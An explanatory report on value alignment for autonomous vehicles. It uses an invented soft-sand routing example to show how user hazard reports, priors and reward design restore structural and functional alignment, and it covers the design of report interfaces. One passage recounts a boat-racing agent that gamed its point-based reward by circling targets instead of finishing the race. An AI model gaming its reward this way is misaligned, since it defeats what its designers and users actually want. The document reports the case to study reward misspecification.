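# Letting a user report hazards that an autonomous vehicle cannot sense

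## The problem: a hazard the user can see and the vehicle cannot

An autonomous vehicle chooses its own route and controls its own speed and steering. It relies on sensors such as cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. No affordable set of sensors detects everything that matters to the vehicle's user. For example, a driverless truck may have no sensor that can tell soft sand from firm sand at a distance, though a person can often spot the soft patch in an aerial photograph.

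That person can pass the observation on in a *hazard report*, a statement made while the vehicle is running that a named place contains a named hazard. The *operator* sends the report. Below, the operator is also the *user*, the person whose interests the vehicle serves, except where a passage separates the two.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

Autonomous vehicles generally run a loop. Sensors take measurements, and software turns them into a description of the situation. A decision rule uses that description to compare the available actions and choose one, the motors and brakes carry it out, and the loop repeats with new measurements. A *percept* is any piece of information about the world that reaches the decision system. Most percepts come from sensors, but a message from a person is also a percept, which is why hazard reports can work.

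*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a small driving program written in Icarus, a language for agents that sense, think and act in a repeating cycle. The program drives one car among several hundred on a simulated three-lane freeway. It perceives only its target speed, whether there are cars in six positions around it, how fast each is moving relative to it, the gaps in front and behind, and whether it can change lanes safely. Its six actions are to speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, hold its speed, move one lane left, move one lane right, and brake hard.

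In every cycle, the program works down a ranked list. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes. If not, but a slower car is ahead in the same lane, the program chooses among changing lanes, slowing down and cruising. The next priorities are reaching the target speed and then responding to any faster car coming up behind. If nothing on the list applies, the car cruises.

Where the list leaves a choice open, Icarus estimates the long-run reward of each option and takes the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the current observations, so these observations are the program's entire description of the road. Two stretches that match on every observation get the same estimates and the same action, even if one of them has a sheet of ice on it. Practice doesn't fix this, because the program can only adjust the weights on the observations it has, and the best it can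 learn from them is a compromise between icy stretches and dry ones.

One reason to limit what the car observes is that it learns more slowly with a richer description. Shapiro and Gervasio predicted that extra parameters in the value estimates would eventually leave a passenger with fewer decisions to correct, but that the car would take longer to reach that point. They had not yet tested this. They did compare a hand-written program of 24 state-action pairs (a situation together with a possible action) with an unstructured one of more than 20,000 alternatives. The small program learned roughly a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 rounds of learning. The experiment reduced the options but not the percepts, so it is only indirect evidence about sensing. Still, it gives a designer a decent reason to keep the design simple, which means leaving out some things that users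 care about.

### Reward and utility

The Icarus car maximises its *reward*, which a designer can define only in terms of things the vehicle can represent. *Utility* measures how good an outcome is for the user, and it includes whatever the user cares about, whether or not the vehicle can represent it.

In another of the freeway experiments, Shapiro and Gervasio trained a single driving program with different reward functions. The "airport driver" loses reward as its speed departs from the target. The "safe driver" loses reward when the time to impact with a car ahead or behind gets short. The "goldfish driver" carries an imaginary fishbowl and loses reward for every manoeuvre, and the "reckless driver" gains reward from near misses. Although the cars had identical skills, their different rewards led them to drive very differently. The safe driver kept the longest gap to the car in front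 and strayed furthest from its target speed, which was not part of its reward.

The goldfish driver's car cannot sense a fish, so its reward penalises manoeuvres as a stand-in. The penalty works, since this car cut in front of faster vehicles less than any of the others, but it also followed the car ahead most closely. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute the close following to a cruise-control effect, in which a driver that resists changing speed gradually closes in on the car in front. A real owner of a fishbowl would presumably mind the tailgating, but the reward does not penalise it.

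Gaps of this kind are common. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats them as unavoidable because designers cannot think of every circumstance when they write rewards. In its example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it scored. The system learned to score well by circling the point-earning targets, and it never finished the race.

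In the boat race, finishing was an event inside the game, so a designer who noticed the mistake could have changed the reward to count finishing. If a truck's reward ignores soft sand, a designer can add a penalty for driving onto it, but the truck will drive as before because it cannot sense where the sand is.

### Why some ground escapes the sensors

Terrain hazards escape onboard sensors for several different reasons.

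Cameras and lidar miss soft ground under a firm crust because they detect only the surface, while the user needs to know how much weight the ground a few inches down will bear. A thin crust over loose sand can look just like one over hard clay. Wheel slip and sinkage are good evidence of soft ground, but the vehicle can measure them only once its wheels are already on that ground.

Muddy water hides the bottom from a camera, and water absorbs or reflects away much of the near-infrared light that common lidars use. From the bank, a ford deep enough to reach the windows may look much the same to these sensors as one that reaches only the hubcaps.

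A washout, where a flood has carried off part of the track, is easy to detect from close by. But if it lies an hour's drive away, beyond a crest or around a bend, even a perfectly working sensor can't detect it until the vehicle has driven most of that hour down the wrong road, too late to inform the choice of route.

A person with overhead imagery can see the whole route before the vehicle sets off. Like the vehicle's sensors, an aerial photograph records only the surface, so the person has to infer soft ground from a pale strip of windblown sand across a track, or from old wheel marks that swerve around a patch for no visible reason. Images from two seasons may show that a ford doubles in width every spring. Local knowledge goes further, because a farmer who pulled a pickup out of a hollow on the route last March knows of a hazard that no image shows.

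The user can be wrong, because a flood may have changed the ground since the photograph was taken, and people misread shadows. Software could often read the same imagery, but somebody would have to build it and check it for this kind of ground, which amounts to adding a sensor, and the list of hazards would keep changing in the meantime. James Gunderson and Cheryl Martin chaired a 2004 symposium on long-running autonomous systems for AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. In the *Preface* to the symposium papers, they warn that over extended operation, obstacles will appear for which nobody has explicitly prepared the system. A person can report a kind of hazard that the designers never listed, but the report only helps if the vehicle has some way to accept it.

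### The sand example

The rest of this report uses one invented example. Its numbers do not come from a real site or vehicle and were chosen only because they are easy to check.

A vehicle has to reach a camp, either by a shortcut across open ground or by a detour on a gravel road. The shortcut has a 0.10 chance of soft sand, which would bog the vehicle down and cost the user 100. The detour is safe but costs 5 for the extra time and fuel. A clear shortcut costs 0, the baseline for the other figures. Costs are negative utilities, so lower is better.

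The 0.10 is a *prior*, the probability of a hazard at a place before any report about that place. It can be read as a frequency: of a hundred stretches of ground that look like this one, about ten would turn out soft. Whoever sets the prior might base it on past trips, a soil map, or a guess.

To compare a gamble with a sure thing, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the *expected cost*. For the shortcut it is

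$$0.10 \times 100 + 0.90 \times 0 = 10.$$

The detour costs 5 whatever the ground is like, so on the prior alone the detour is better. Now let the chance of sand be any number $p$. The shortcut's expected cost is $100p$, and it beats the detour only when

$$100p < 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.05.$$

At exactly 0.05 there is nothing to choose between the routes. Below it the vehicle should take the shortcut, and above it the detour.

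The threshold is the ratio of two losses, 5 for the detour and 100 for bogging down. These numbers imply that the user would be indifferent between taking the detour for sure and a 1 in 20 chance of getting stuck. For a user who finds that gamble alarming, the loss from bogging down is more than 100. If the site is a day's walk from the nearest winch and the true loss is 500, the threshold falls to 0.01. If the loss is still 100 for bogging down but 20 for the detour, the threshold rises to 0.20, and the shortcut becomes the right choice at the original prior.

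A report changes the probability of sand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the new value, called the *posterior*. The choice of route depends only on whether the posterior is above or below 0.05. A report that lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.07 leaves the vehicle on the detour, while one that lowers it to 0.02 leads the vehicle to take the shortcut, at an expected cost of 2.

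If the vehicle already uses the 0.10 prior and the true costs, it takes the detour without any report. Even an accurate report of sand on the shortcut would not affect its route, but a report that the ground is firm would change it.

A vehicle whose decision system has no place for sand cannot account for the 0.10 probability of needing recovery. It compares a cost of 0 for the shortcut with 5 for the detour and drives straight across. The user's expected cost is 10, twice that of the detour. Over a hundred such trips, the user should expect about ten recoveries and a total cost of 1,000, compared with 500 for the detour. Around ninety of those trips will go well, so anyone who watches only a few may conclude that the vehicle chooses its routes sensibly.

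### Where the question comes from

Economists and legal scholars have long studied delegation as the principal-agent problem. A principal, say the owner of a firm, gives a task to an agent, say a manager, whose interests differ from the owner's. The usual remedy is to give the agent an incentive to do what the principal wants, such as a share of the profits.

Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, studied a version of the principal-agent problem in which the principal is a user and the agent is an artifact with a limited set of percepts and actions. This adds a difficulty, because the user and the artifact do not share a description of the problem. An owner and a manager may want different things, but both can read the accounts. If a user is thinking about soft sand and the truck registers only slope, distance and obstacles, the sand is missing from the truck's description.

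The paper appeared in AAAI's symposium volume *Safe Learning Agents*. Shapiro and Shachter set out necessary conditions for trust between such unlike parties and proved that a designer can always bring those conditions about, with a proof that shows how to do it. In Shapiro and Gervasio's later wording, there are two kinds of alignment. Structural alignment concerns which features of the world the vehicle's choices can affect, and functional alignment concerns whether the vehicle chooses what the user would prefer.

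Shapiro and Gervasio noted that Icarus interacted with the user only at design time, before the vehicle was on the road. They planned to let a passenger give advice during the drive, such as "Slow down!" or "Change lanes to the right!" The car would obey any legal instruction and adjust its weights so that the preferred action would score higher the next time that context arose.

Advice of that sort specifies what the vehicle should do, whereas a hazard report describes what is there, and the difference is large for sand. Suppose a passenger spots soft ground, overrules the vehicle and sends it round by the gravel road. The vehicle cannot perceive sand, so the learning rule has to attribute the correction to whatever the vehicle did sense at the time, perhaps flat open ground and a short distance to go. The vehicle may then learn a general preference against flat open ground, including the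 nine stretches in ten that are firm, even though the passenger only meant to report a fact about one hollow.

People hesitate to deploy autonomous systems because they see them as risky. In a 2004 paper for the AAAI symposium *Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Systems over Extended Operation*, chaired by Gunderson and Martin, Shapiro argued more broadly that the problem is communication, although people usually blame the machine's skills. He thought the agent needs a better representation of the user's interests so that its choices stop producing unintended effects.

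This is mostly right for the sand example. The truck that bogs down may have steered flawlessly into the sand. Skill still matters, since the penalty of 100 would be much lower if the truck could work its own way out of soft ground. But a better representation of the user's interests is also not enough by itself. Even if a designer gives the truck the exact figure of 100 for bogging down, the truck can't tell which ground is soft unless someone tells it something about the place.

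## When a missing percept breaks alignment, and what a report adds

The truck picks the detour with the 0.10 prior alone, without any information specific to this shortcut. A report about the shortcut itself lets it do better. The exact definitions of structural and functional alignment help to distinguish these two benefits.

### Structural and functional alignment

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to everything the vehicle might perceive. Let $\pi$ stand for the policy, $U$ for the user's utility, and $x$ for the features that enter the vehicle's reward. Shapiro and Gervasio define *structural alignment* as a conditional independence: the vehicle can affect the user's utility only through features that also count in its reward. In symbols,

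$$U \perp \pi \mid x.$$

In words, someone who already has $x$ learns nothing more about the user's utility by finding out which policy the vehicle followed.

*Functional alignment* holds when the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility for the user. A vehicle can be functionally aligned by luck. For example, if the chance of sand were 0.03, the user would prefer the shortcut, and a truck that ignored sand would also take it.

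Structural alignment alone does not make a vehicle choose well, because a designer can pick the right features and attach the wrong numbers to them. The right numbers are the user's expected utilities:

$$R(x) = E[U \mid x].$$

With this reward, the expected reward of every policy equals its expected utility:

$$E[R(x) \mid \pi] = E\big[\,E[U \mid x] \,\big|\, \pi\big] = E\big[\,E[U \mid x, \pi] \,\big|\, \pi\big] = E[U \mid \pi].$$

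The first step substitutes the definition of $R$. The second uses structural alignment, which means that conditioning on $\pi$ as well as $x$ does not change the inner expectation. The last uses the law of total expectation, which says that the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. Functional alignment follows because the two expectations are equal for every policy, so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

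The equality is stronger than functional alignment requires. Doubling every reward, or adding 7 to all of them, would leave the best policy unchanged.

Adding a ridge track to the sand example shows what goes wrong without structural alignment. Suppose the ridge is as quick as the shortcut and always firm, and travel time is the only feature in the reward. The user's utility on a quick trip averages −10 if the truck always takes the shortcut, 0 if it always takes the ridge, and −5 if it chooses between them with equal probability. So $E[U \mid \text{quick trip}]$ depends on the policy, and whatever value the designer assigns to a quick trip, the truck will be indifferent between the ridge and the sand.

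The proof treats a trip as a single outcome. On a long drive, the designer may prefer to score each moment and add up the scores, but this works only if the user's utility adds up in the same way. For instance, Icarus discounts future reward, so later rewards count for less. The resulting sum does not match the utility of a user who minds a breakdown tomorrow as much as one today.

### Three rewards for the same truck

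In the two-route example, a *time-only* reward penalizes the truck for the time and fuel that its map predicts, which is 0 for the shortcut and 5 for the detour. The truck takes the shortcut, and the user's expected loss is 10. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a model with limited resources to analyse the loss caused by rewards like this one, which refer to only part of what the principal wants.

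It is more sensible to make the route itself a feature than to repair the time-only reward by subtracting 10 for every quick trip. That repair would work while there are only two routes, because travel time then identifies the route, but it would fail once the ridge track opened.

A *prior-based* reward does this. It charges the detour 5 and charges the shortcut for the average damage that sand does there:

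$$R(\text{shortcut}) = -(0.10 \times 100) = -10, \qquad R(\text{detour}) = -5.$$

The truck takes the detour. It still cannot tell a soft stretch from a firm one, but it is aligned because the expected reward of every policy available to it equals the user's expected utility. This is also true of mixed policies. If the truck takes the shortcut on a fraction $q$ of its trips, its expected reward and the user's expected utility are both $-10q - 5(1-q)$.

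Suppose an operator examines the shortcut before every trip, tells the truck what she found, and is never wrong. If the designer adds this message to the percepts but leaves the reward unchanged, structural alignment breaks again. The user loses nothing on shortcut trips if the truck takes the shortcut only after hearing that it is firm, but she loses 10 on average if the truck takes it regardless of the message. A reward that contains only the route cannot distinguish these cases, so it subtracts 10 in both, and the truck keeps taking the detour even when the operator has just told it that the ground is firm. Anything the truck can perceive that carries information about sand must therefore also go into $x$.

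A *report-based* reward puts it there. For the shortcut, it charges 100 times the posterior, the probability of sand after the report. With a faultless operator the charge is 100 when she reports sand and 0 when she reports firm ground. The truck then detours on one trip in ten, and the user's expected cost is

$$0.10 \times 5 + 0.90 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

Real operators miss things and raise false alarms, so the posterior usually lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the result is worse than 0.5. If the posterior is correct, the average result cannot be worse than 5, because the truck can still ignore the reports and always take the detour.

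| Reward | Charge for the shortcut | Charge for the detour | Route | User's expected cost | Functionally aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-only | 0 | 5 | Shortcut | 10 | No |
| Prior-based | 10 | 5 | Detour | 5 | Yes |
| Report-based, faultless operator | 100 after a report of sand, 0 after a report of firm ground | 5 | Detour on one trip in ten | 0.5 | Yes |

The prior restores alignment without any report, and reports improve what an aligned truck can achieve. Over a hundred trips, using the prior saves the user 500, and faultless reports save her another 450. If the prior is about right, more than half of the possible saving in this example comes from that one number, which a designer can enter before the truck leaves the yard.

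The 2003 paper gives no example of a reported hazard, but its condition also applies to reported hazards because the proof does not depend on where a percept comes from.

### Constructing the reward

Shapiro and Gervasio describe a two-step procedure for aligning a vehicle with its user and credit the proof behind it to Shapiro's 2001 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Value-driven agents*.

Designers first give the vehicle *surrogate features*, which it can represent and which stand in for some of what determines the user's utility. In the freeway experiments, speed changes and lane changes stood in for upsetting a fishbowl. A hazard report is also a surrogate feature. The truck cannot represent how much weight the ground will bear, but it can record that an operator has marked a place as soft.

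Next, in the assessment step, the designers put the vehicle and a person in the same situation at the same time. The vehicle describes the situation as $x$, and the person describes it as $y$, which is usually richer. She states her expected utility, and the designers enter it as the vehicle's reward for $x$.

This is hard because many different $y$ can share one $x$. Firm flat ground and soft flat ground look the same to the truck. A person standing on a firm stretch may say that crossing it should carry no penalty, which is right for that stretch but wrong as a penalty for all ground that looks the same to the truck. She has to judge firm and soft ground together, in the proportions the truck will encounter. If the designers only take her to places where a truck got stuck, the penalty she gives will be too high.

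Shapiro and Gervasio say that a designer can always establish structural alignment, because $x$ can be the full set of the vehicle's actions and observations. The reason is easy to check. Let $h$ be the complete record of what the vehicle observed and did, $h_t$ the part of that record available before action $a_t$, and $w$ everything else that matters to the user. The probability of a particular world together with a particular record is

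$$P(w, h \mid \pi) = g(w, h) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The factor $g$ collects everything that belongs to the world: where the sand lies, what the sensors return, what happens after each action. The product collects the vehicle's own choices, and $w$ does not appear in it, since the vehicle can act only on its record. Conditioning on $h$ therefore cancels the product:

$$P(w \mid h, \pi) = \frac{g(w, h)}{\sum_{w'} g(w', h)}.$$

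The policy has dropped out, so $h$ satisfies the independence condition for any user and any vehicle.

An implicit assumption in $g$ is that a policy affects the world only through the vehicle's actions. This holds for a truck crossing empty desert, but it can fail around other people. If pedestrians learn that a certain car always yields, they may step into the road more often, and then the car's policy changes their behaviour before the car has done anything.

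The complete record always works, but it is very hard to assess. Suppose we sort the Icarus car's percepts very coarsely. Each of the four diagonal positions around it is empty or holds a slower or a faster car, which makes three cases. The positions directly ahead and directly behind are each empty or hold a slower or a faster car at one of three distances, which makes seven cases. The total is $3^4 \times 7^2 = 3{,}969$ situations, and with six actions in each, 23,814 judgements. At one a minute, a person would need about 400 hours. That count leaves out the target speed and all history. If the last two moments mattered instead of just the last, the number would pass 500 million.

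Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledge that assessment can become very large without good surrogate features, and in 2003 they were still looking for ways to reduce the effort. Without a report, the truck would need features such as the colour, brightness and texture of each patch of ground, with a judgement for every combination. If the user reports sand or firm ground, only a couple of cases need judging.

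The procedure is also awkward because each reward is a value multiplied by a belief. The penalty of 10 for the shortcut is a loss of 100 for getting stuck times a probability of 0.10. If the truck moves to a district where only 2% of such ground is soft, the right penalty becomes 2, even though the user's feelings about getting stuck haven't changed. Suppose a second truck has a loss of 20 and a probability of 0.50. Its penalty is also 10, so on an ordinary day the two trucks behave identically. Then a flood raises the penalty for the detour to 30, and the operator confirms that there is sand on the shortcut. The first truck takes the detour because its loss for getting stuck is 100, but the second drives into the sand because its loss is only 20.

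A designer who stores the loss and the probability separately can update one without changing the other, and using a report requires this separation. The essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the general difficulty that people mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly. Even an operator with a photograph has to infer that sand is soft.

### The guarantee

Shapiro and Gervasio use the equality of expected reward and expected utility to derive what they call the "be all you can be" guarantee, that an aligned vehicle will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility. The user can be sure of this before the vehicle starts learning on the road, because the equality covers every policy, including those the vehicle has not learned yet.

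An aligned truck does only as well as it can, which with the prior-based reward means an expected loss of 5. A user who can tolerate an expected loss of only 1 per trip should not send it out, even if it is aligned. Reports improve the best it can do by giving it new policies, such as crossing only after a report of firm ground. The guarantee also applies only on average, so a truck with an excellent operator will still bog down now and then on ground where crossing was the right decision.

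A learning vehicle also has to find its best policy. Icarus learns with an algorithm called SHARSHA, which Shapiro proved converges under a standard set of Markov assumptions. These usually require that what happens next depend only on the current situation and action. If the truck sank in hidden sand at a particular spot yesterday, it will probably sink there today, but its sensors may return the same readings as they did before it sank. Unless the truck keeps a record of places, the assumption fails and the convergence proof no longer applies. The reward would still be the right one to maximize, but the truck might not learn the policy that does so.

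### What the freeway experiments tested

*Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) reports the experiment with the airport, safe, goldfish and reckless drivers. The simulated freeway was an endless loop with no entrances or exits. One car learned, while the others followed a fixed table that matched situations to actions. The learning car's driving program is a hierarchy of plans, so SHARSHA adjusted the estimates for the whole chain of plans in use at each moment, for example driving, then avoiding trouble, then braking. Shapiro and Langley compared the four drivers on five measures: deviation from target speed, following distance, lane changes, speed changes and how often they cut in front of faster vehicles.

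The large differences between the four drivers' habits show that the reward substantially affects behaviour in this setting. Alignment requires this, because if the program had fixed nearly every choice, even a perfect reward would have had little effect.

The experiment did not test alignment itself, because it had no user. The researchers wrote the rewards for four imaginary characters. Nobody assessed a real passenger's expected utility and then checked whether the car drove as that passenger wished. The 2003 paper's argument for alignment is its proof. None of the experiments included a hazard that mattered to someone and that the car could not perceive.

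The reckless driver's reward favours near misses, yet the driver never simply rams the car in front, because the reward does not affect emergency braking. The list of permitted actions keeps that car safe, so a good safety record is weak evidence that a vehicle's reward is aligned.

Shapiro and Gervasio also planned a version in which a passenger gives advice. They meant to measure disapproval by tracking the probability of a correction over driving time, and to add a questionnaire. This would have come much closer to testing functional alignment, but it would still have counted only the mistakes the passenger noticed. A passenger who also can't see the sand won't correct a truck heading for it.

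### When the user knows more than she has reported

Suppose the user looked at a photograph this morning and now puts the chance of sand on the shortcut at 0.02. She has not reported this, so the truck uses 0.10 and takes the detour, which costs 5. On her information, the shortcut's expected cost is 2. The truck is doing its best for her in the sense the guarantee defines, but she can reasonably object that it is wasting her time.

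The essay *Policy Alignment* argues that an agent can learn a person's utility function, try to optimise it, and still not be perfectly aligned with that person. A difference in beliefs is enough to cause this. The truck here has both of the user's losses exactly right (5 and 100) and still picks the route she would reject.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, keep the accuracy of an agent's beliefs separate from the alignment of its values. They build on a theorem by Dorst and others about a person and an agent with the same values. The theorem states that she should be willing to hand over any decision whatever to the agent exactly when she *totally trusts* it, meaning that for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

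$$E_{\text{user}}\big[X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X) \geq t\big] \geq t.$$

Total trust requires that if the user learns that the agent expects at least $t$, she comes to expect at least $t$ as well. Let $X$ be the utility of the detour minus that of the shortcut. The truck expects $X$ to be $-5 - (-10) = 5$, while the user expects $-5 - (-2) = -3$. Learning the truck's figure doesn't change hers, because she already knows that it comes from the prior, so total trust fails. If she reports what she saw and the truck's probability also falls to 0.02, both expect $-3$ and choose the shortcut. The report therefore raises expected utility and also gives her a reason to leave the decision to the truck.

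Herrmann and colleagues regard total trust as rare in practice, but they show that people can sensibly delegate under much weaker conditions when the range of decisions is narrow. In one of their examples, a person who will face a bet on rain can leave the choice to a badly underconfident adviser, who gives rain a 60% chance when it is certain and a 40% chance when it is certain to stay dry. She should let the adviser decide, even though at some prices she would turn out to disagree with the decision. Similarly, in the sand example, if a report of firm ground lowers the operator's probability to 0.01 and the truck's only to 0.04, both are below the threshold of 0.05 and the route is the same. Their disagreement affects the route only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities.

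The natural reply to the objection is that "best" has to mean best given the information the vehicle has, because no machine can act on a photograph it has never received. This reply seems right, but it makes the guarantee depend on what the user tells the vehicle. If she finds the reporting method too tedious to use, she will lose money even if the rest of the design is perfect.

The reply does not settle what to do when the user and the vehicle have the same evidence but interpret it differently. Shapiro and Gervasio set the reward to the human's expected utility, which depends on her beliefs as well as her values. Suppose she is sure that only one such stretch in a hundred is soft, while the trip records show ten. A penalty of 1 for the shortcut then satisfies the definition, and the truck bogs down ten times in a hundred trips while remaining aligned with her expectations. It would be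 better to take the losses from her and the probabilities from the best evidence available, which may well be hers for a particular hollow and is probably the trip records for the district as a whole. "Best for the user" would then mean best by her values on the combined evidence, and she would sometimes disagree with the result.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly treats objectives, information, and the question of whose interests count as distinct sources of misalignment. LaCroix uses "structural" to refer to governance, not conditional independence.

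### When the user cannot state her expected utility

The construction also assumes that someone can supply $E[U \mid x]$. Few people can say offhand how much they value a stretch of flat ground with a 10% chance of sand, let alone make thousands of such judgments.

Part of this difficulty disappears if the designer asks the user only how bad getting stuck would be for her and takes the frequency from trip records, instead of asking her for the product of the two. Her answer may not need to be precise either. At a prior of 0.10, the detour is the better route whenever the loss from bogging down is more than $5 / 0.10 = 50$, so a user who can't decide between 80 and 300 gets the detour either way.

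If her range straddles 50, the truck can ask her how large the loss would be. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats a stated reward as evidence about what the person wants, so the system remains uncertain about what that is and has a reason to seek supervision. If the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80, the shortcut has an expected loss of 2 or 8, which averages 5, the same as the detour. If the truck asks first, it can take the shortcut when the answer is 20 and the detour when it is 80, which lowers the average to 3.5. Asking is therefore worth 1.5 to the user, less the nuisance of answering.

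Another approach is to learn the numbers from people's choices. Shapiro and Gervasio point to INCA, an assistant that Gervasio and others built to help schedule the response to hazardous-material accidents. INCA shows its user several candidate schedules. When she picks one to develop further, INCA adjusts the weights in its utility function to fit her choice, so she never has to state a utility.

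However, choices can mislead a learner that lacks a percept. If an operator drives across the shortcut nine times in ten because she can see that it is firm, a system that cannot perceive firmness records her as accepting a 10% chance of sand to save 5, and infers that she values the loss from getting stuck at less than 50. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines related failures in learning from people's preferences, where simple models go wrong because their causal assumptions do not hold. One cause it identifies is that users have different objectives. For example, if drivers in a hurry cross the sand, a model that pools everyone's choices may mistake their haste for indifference to getting stuck. The paper recommends collecting data through targeted interventions instead of relying only on observed choices. For the truck, that could mean asking the operator to choose between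 routes whose risks are written next to them. Logging what she had seen of the ground each time she chose would also help.

None of this helps someone whose values cannot be measured on a single scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, and that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. Time, fuel and a winch hire all have prices, but if the shortcut might cross an unmarked burial ground, the user may refuse to name any number of saved hours that would make up for driving over it, and it would be strange to call her irrational.

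Icarus suggests a partial answer, since it keeps the permitted actions separate from the reward. A designer could forbid driving over graves, just as the freeway program requires emergency braking, and let the reward determine everything else. But a prohibition needs a percept as much as a reward does. If the truck has only a probability that graves lie on a route, an absolute ban rules out every route where that probability is above zero, which may be all of them. Somebody then has to choose a cut-off for the acceptable probability, and any cut-off implies how much reward driving over graves should lose. If the detour lowers the reward by 5, a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 implies a loss of 5,000. The user may accept the cut-off and still reject the implied loss, and expected utility has no way to represent that. If an operator can say where the graves are, the user doesn't need a cut-off, at least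 on the routes that the operator has examined.

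## Designing the report: what the operator enters and how reliable it is

The obvious way for an operator to mark graves or soft sand for the truck is to draw them on an on-screen map.

### Facts, preferences and commands

Suppose the operator draws a red polygon around a hollow on the shortcut. The polygon may express a *fact* (the hollow contains soft sand), a *preference* (she would rather the truck kept off it because her neighbour has just sown seed there) or a *command* (the truck must not enter). The truck takes the gravel detour that day in all three cases, so nobody notices if the software misinterprets the polygon.

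The mistake shows up when new information arrives. Suppose the operator was protecting seed, but the software recorded sand. A month later, another operator sees firm ground in a new photograph and reports it. The truck's estimated probability of sand drops, and it drives over the seedlings.

Now suppose the operator meant to report sand, but the software recorded a command not to enter the hollow. If a road crew fills the hollow with gravel, the ban stays in place because it isn't tied to the state of the ground. The truck takes the detour, with its penalty of 5, on every trip until somebody remembers to lift the ban.

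If the software records her report of sand as a preference rather than a fact, it has to assign an arbitrary penalty for crossing, say 30. Added to the shortcut's existing penalty of 10, that makes 40. If a flood raises the detour's penalty to 60, the truck takes the shortcut, drives into the sand and loses 100.

These errors happen because a fact should change a probability, a preference should change a utility, and a command should change the list of permitted actions. Facts are also easier to share. An owner with wider tyres can combine the same report of sand with her own losses, but may not care about the neighbour's seed.

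Shapiro and Gervasio's backseat-driver proposal treats the passenger's spoken advice as both a command and evidence of a preference. The advice can be vague. For example, "Go around that guy!" leaves the car to choose left or right. Shapiro and Gervasio expected users to find it more natural to name an action than to score the car's behaviour with numbers. That seems plausible, and the passenger also doesn't have to explain the command. The car has a chance of learning the right lesson in traffic, where it can usually sense the reason for the command, such as a slow vehicle ahead, but not when the reason is sand that it can't sense.

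People can also express preferences by driving. Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Autonomy*, had a person steer a simulated off-road robot along a trail with patches of mud, rock, water and impassable ground. They define the driver's preference as which of 21 steering commands the driver chooses at each moment. Each command would take the robot along a different short path, and the software calculates how much of that path lies on each type of ground and how close it ends to the trail. A neural network learns from these figures to predict the driver's choice.

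The robot learned the driver's terrain preferences from about five minutes of driving. The ranking, from most to least preferred, was mud, rock, water and impassable ground. In training, the driver chose only between types next to each other in the ranking, yet in testing the robot picked mud when it faced three types at once. But the simulator labelled the terrain in every camera image, so the robot didn't have to detect the mud itself. A truck that can't tell soft ground from firm would lack the label it needs to apply a preference, though a hazard report could supply it.

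So the interface should have separate tools for "the ground is soft here", "I'd rather you kept off" and "do not enter". If an older map contains an unexplained red polygon, the truck can stay out of it and prompt the operator to explain it. In the sand example, staying out adds at most 5 to the cost of each trip until the operator answers.

### What goes into a report

A usable report of a fact has more in it than a shape. For the hollow, it might look like this:

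| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard type | Soft sand | Selects the right prior and the right losses |
| Place | Polygon on the map | Identifies the routes it affects |
| Position error | About 10 m | Limits how much a boundary means |
| Severity | Truck would need a winch | Lets the designer look up the user's loss |
| Confidence | Fairly sure | Separates a clear sighting from a suspicion |
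| Image date | 3 March | Starts the clock for ageing |
| Expiry | Half-life of 60 days | Returns the place to its prior |

A fixed list of hazard types makes reports easy to compare and lets a designer measure how well operators find each type. Precise names may also help operators search. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people looked for particular objects and whole categories of object at the same time. When the categories were the rarer targets, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and 5% of the particular objects. "Pale windblown sand across the track", shown with a few sample photographs, is closer to a particular object than a broad category such as "anything that could stop a truck".

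But searchers neglect the rarer entries on a long list. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people looking for two features at once missed the rarer one more often, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that, with more than two targets, people missed targets more often the rarer they were. It may be better to keep the list short, ask the operator to check the imagery separately for any rare but important hazard, and add an "other" box for unforeseen hazards.

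The operator should describe severity as a physical outcome, such as "it would need a winch", and leave the user to work out the cost. That description stays accurate even if the price of hiring a winch doubles next year. A rating such as "4 out of 5" is ambiguous, and could even be read as how certain she is rather than how severe the outcome would be.

Operators can state their confidence more easily in words than in numbers. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024) describes an experiment in which people marked objects in aerial photographs and rated their confidence in each one on a three-level scale. A designer can later convert an operator's words into probabilities by checking how often her reports were right. If 60 of her 80 "fairly sure" reports on one kind of ground turn out to be right, the phrase means a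 probability of about 0.75 when she uses it there.

*Reporting road event data and sharing with other vehicles* (Fairfield, Herbach and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by the driverless-car developer Waymo, describes a system of this general type in which the reports come mainly from the vehicles themselves. A control system may give each report a confidence level, check it against sensor data or ask a person to check it, and remove duplicate and outdated entries. An entry can also include a proposed way past the obstruction, which a person at a remote computer may supply. This keeps the fact separate from the advice, unlike the red polygon. However, a patent is not evidence that its design works.

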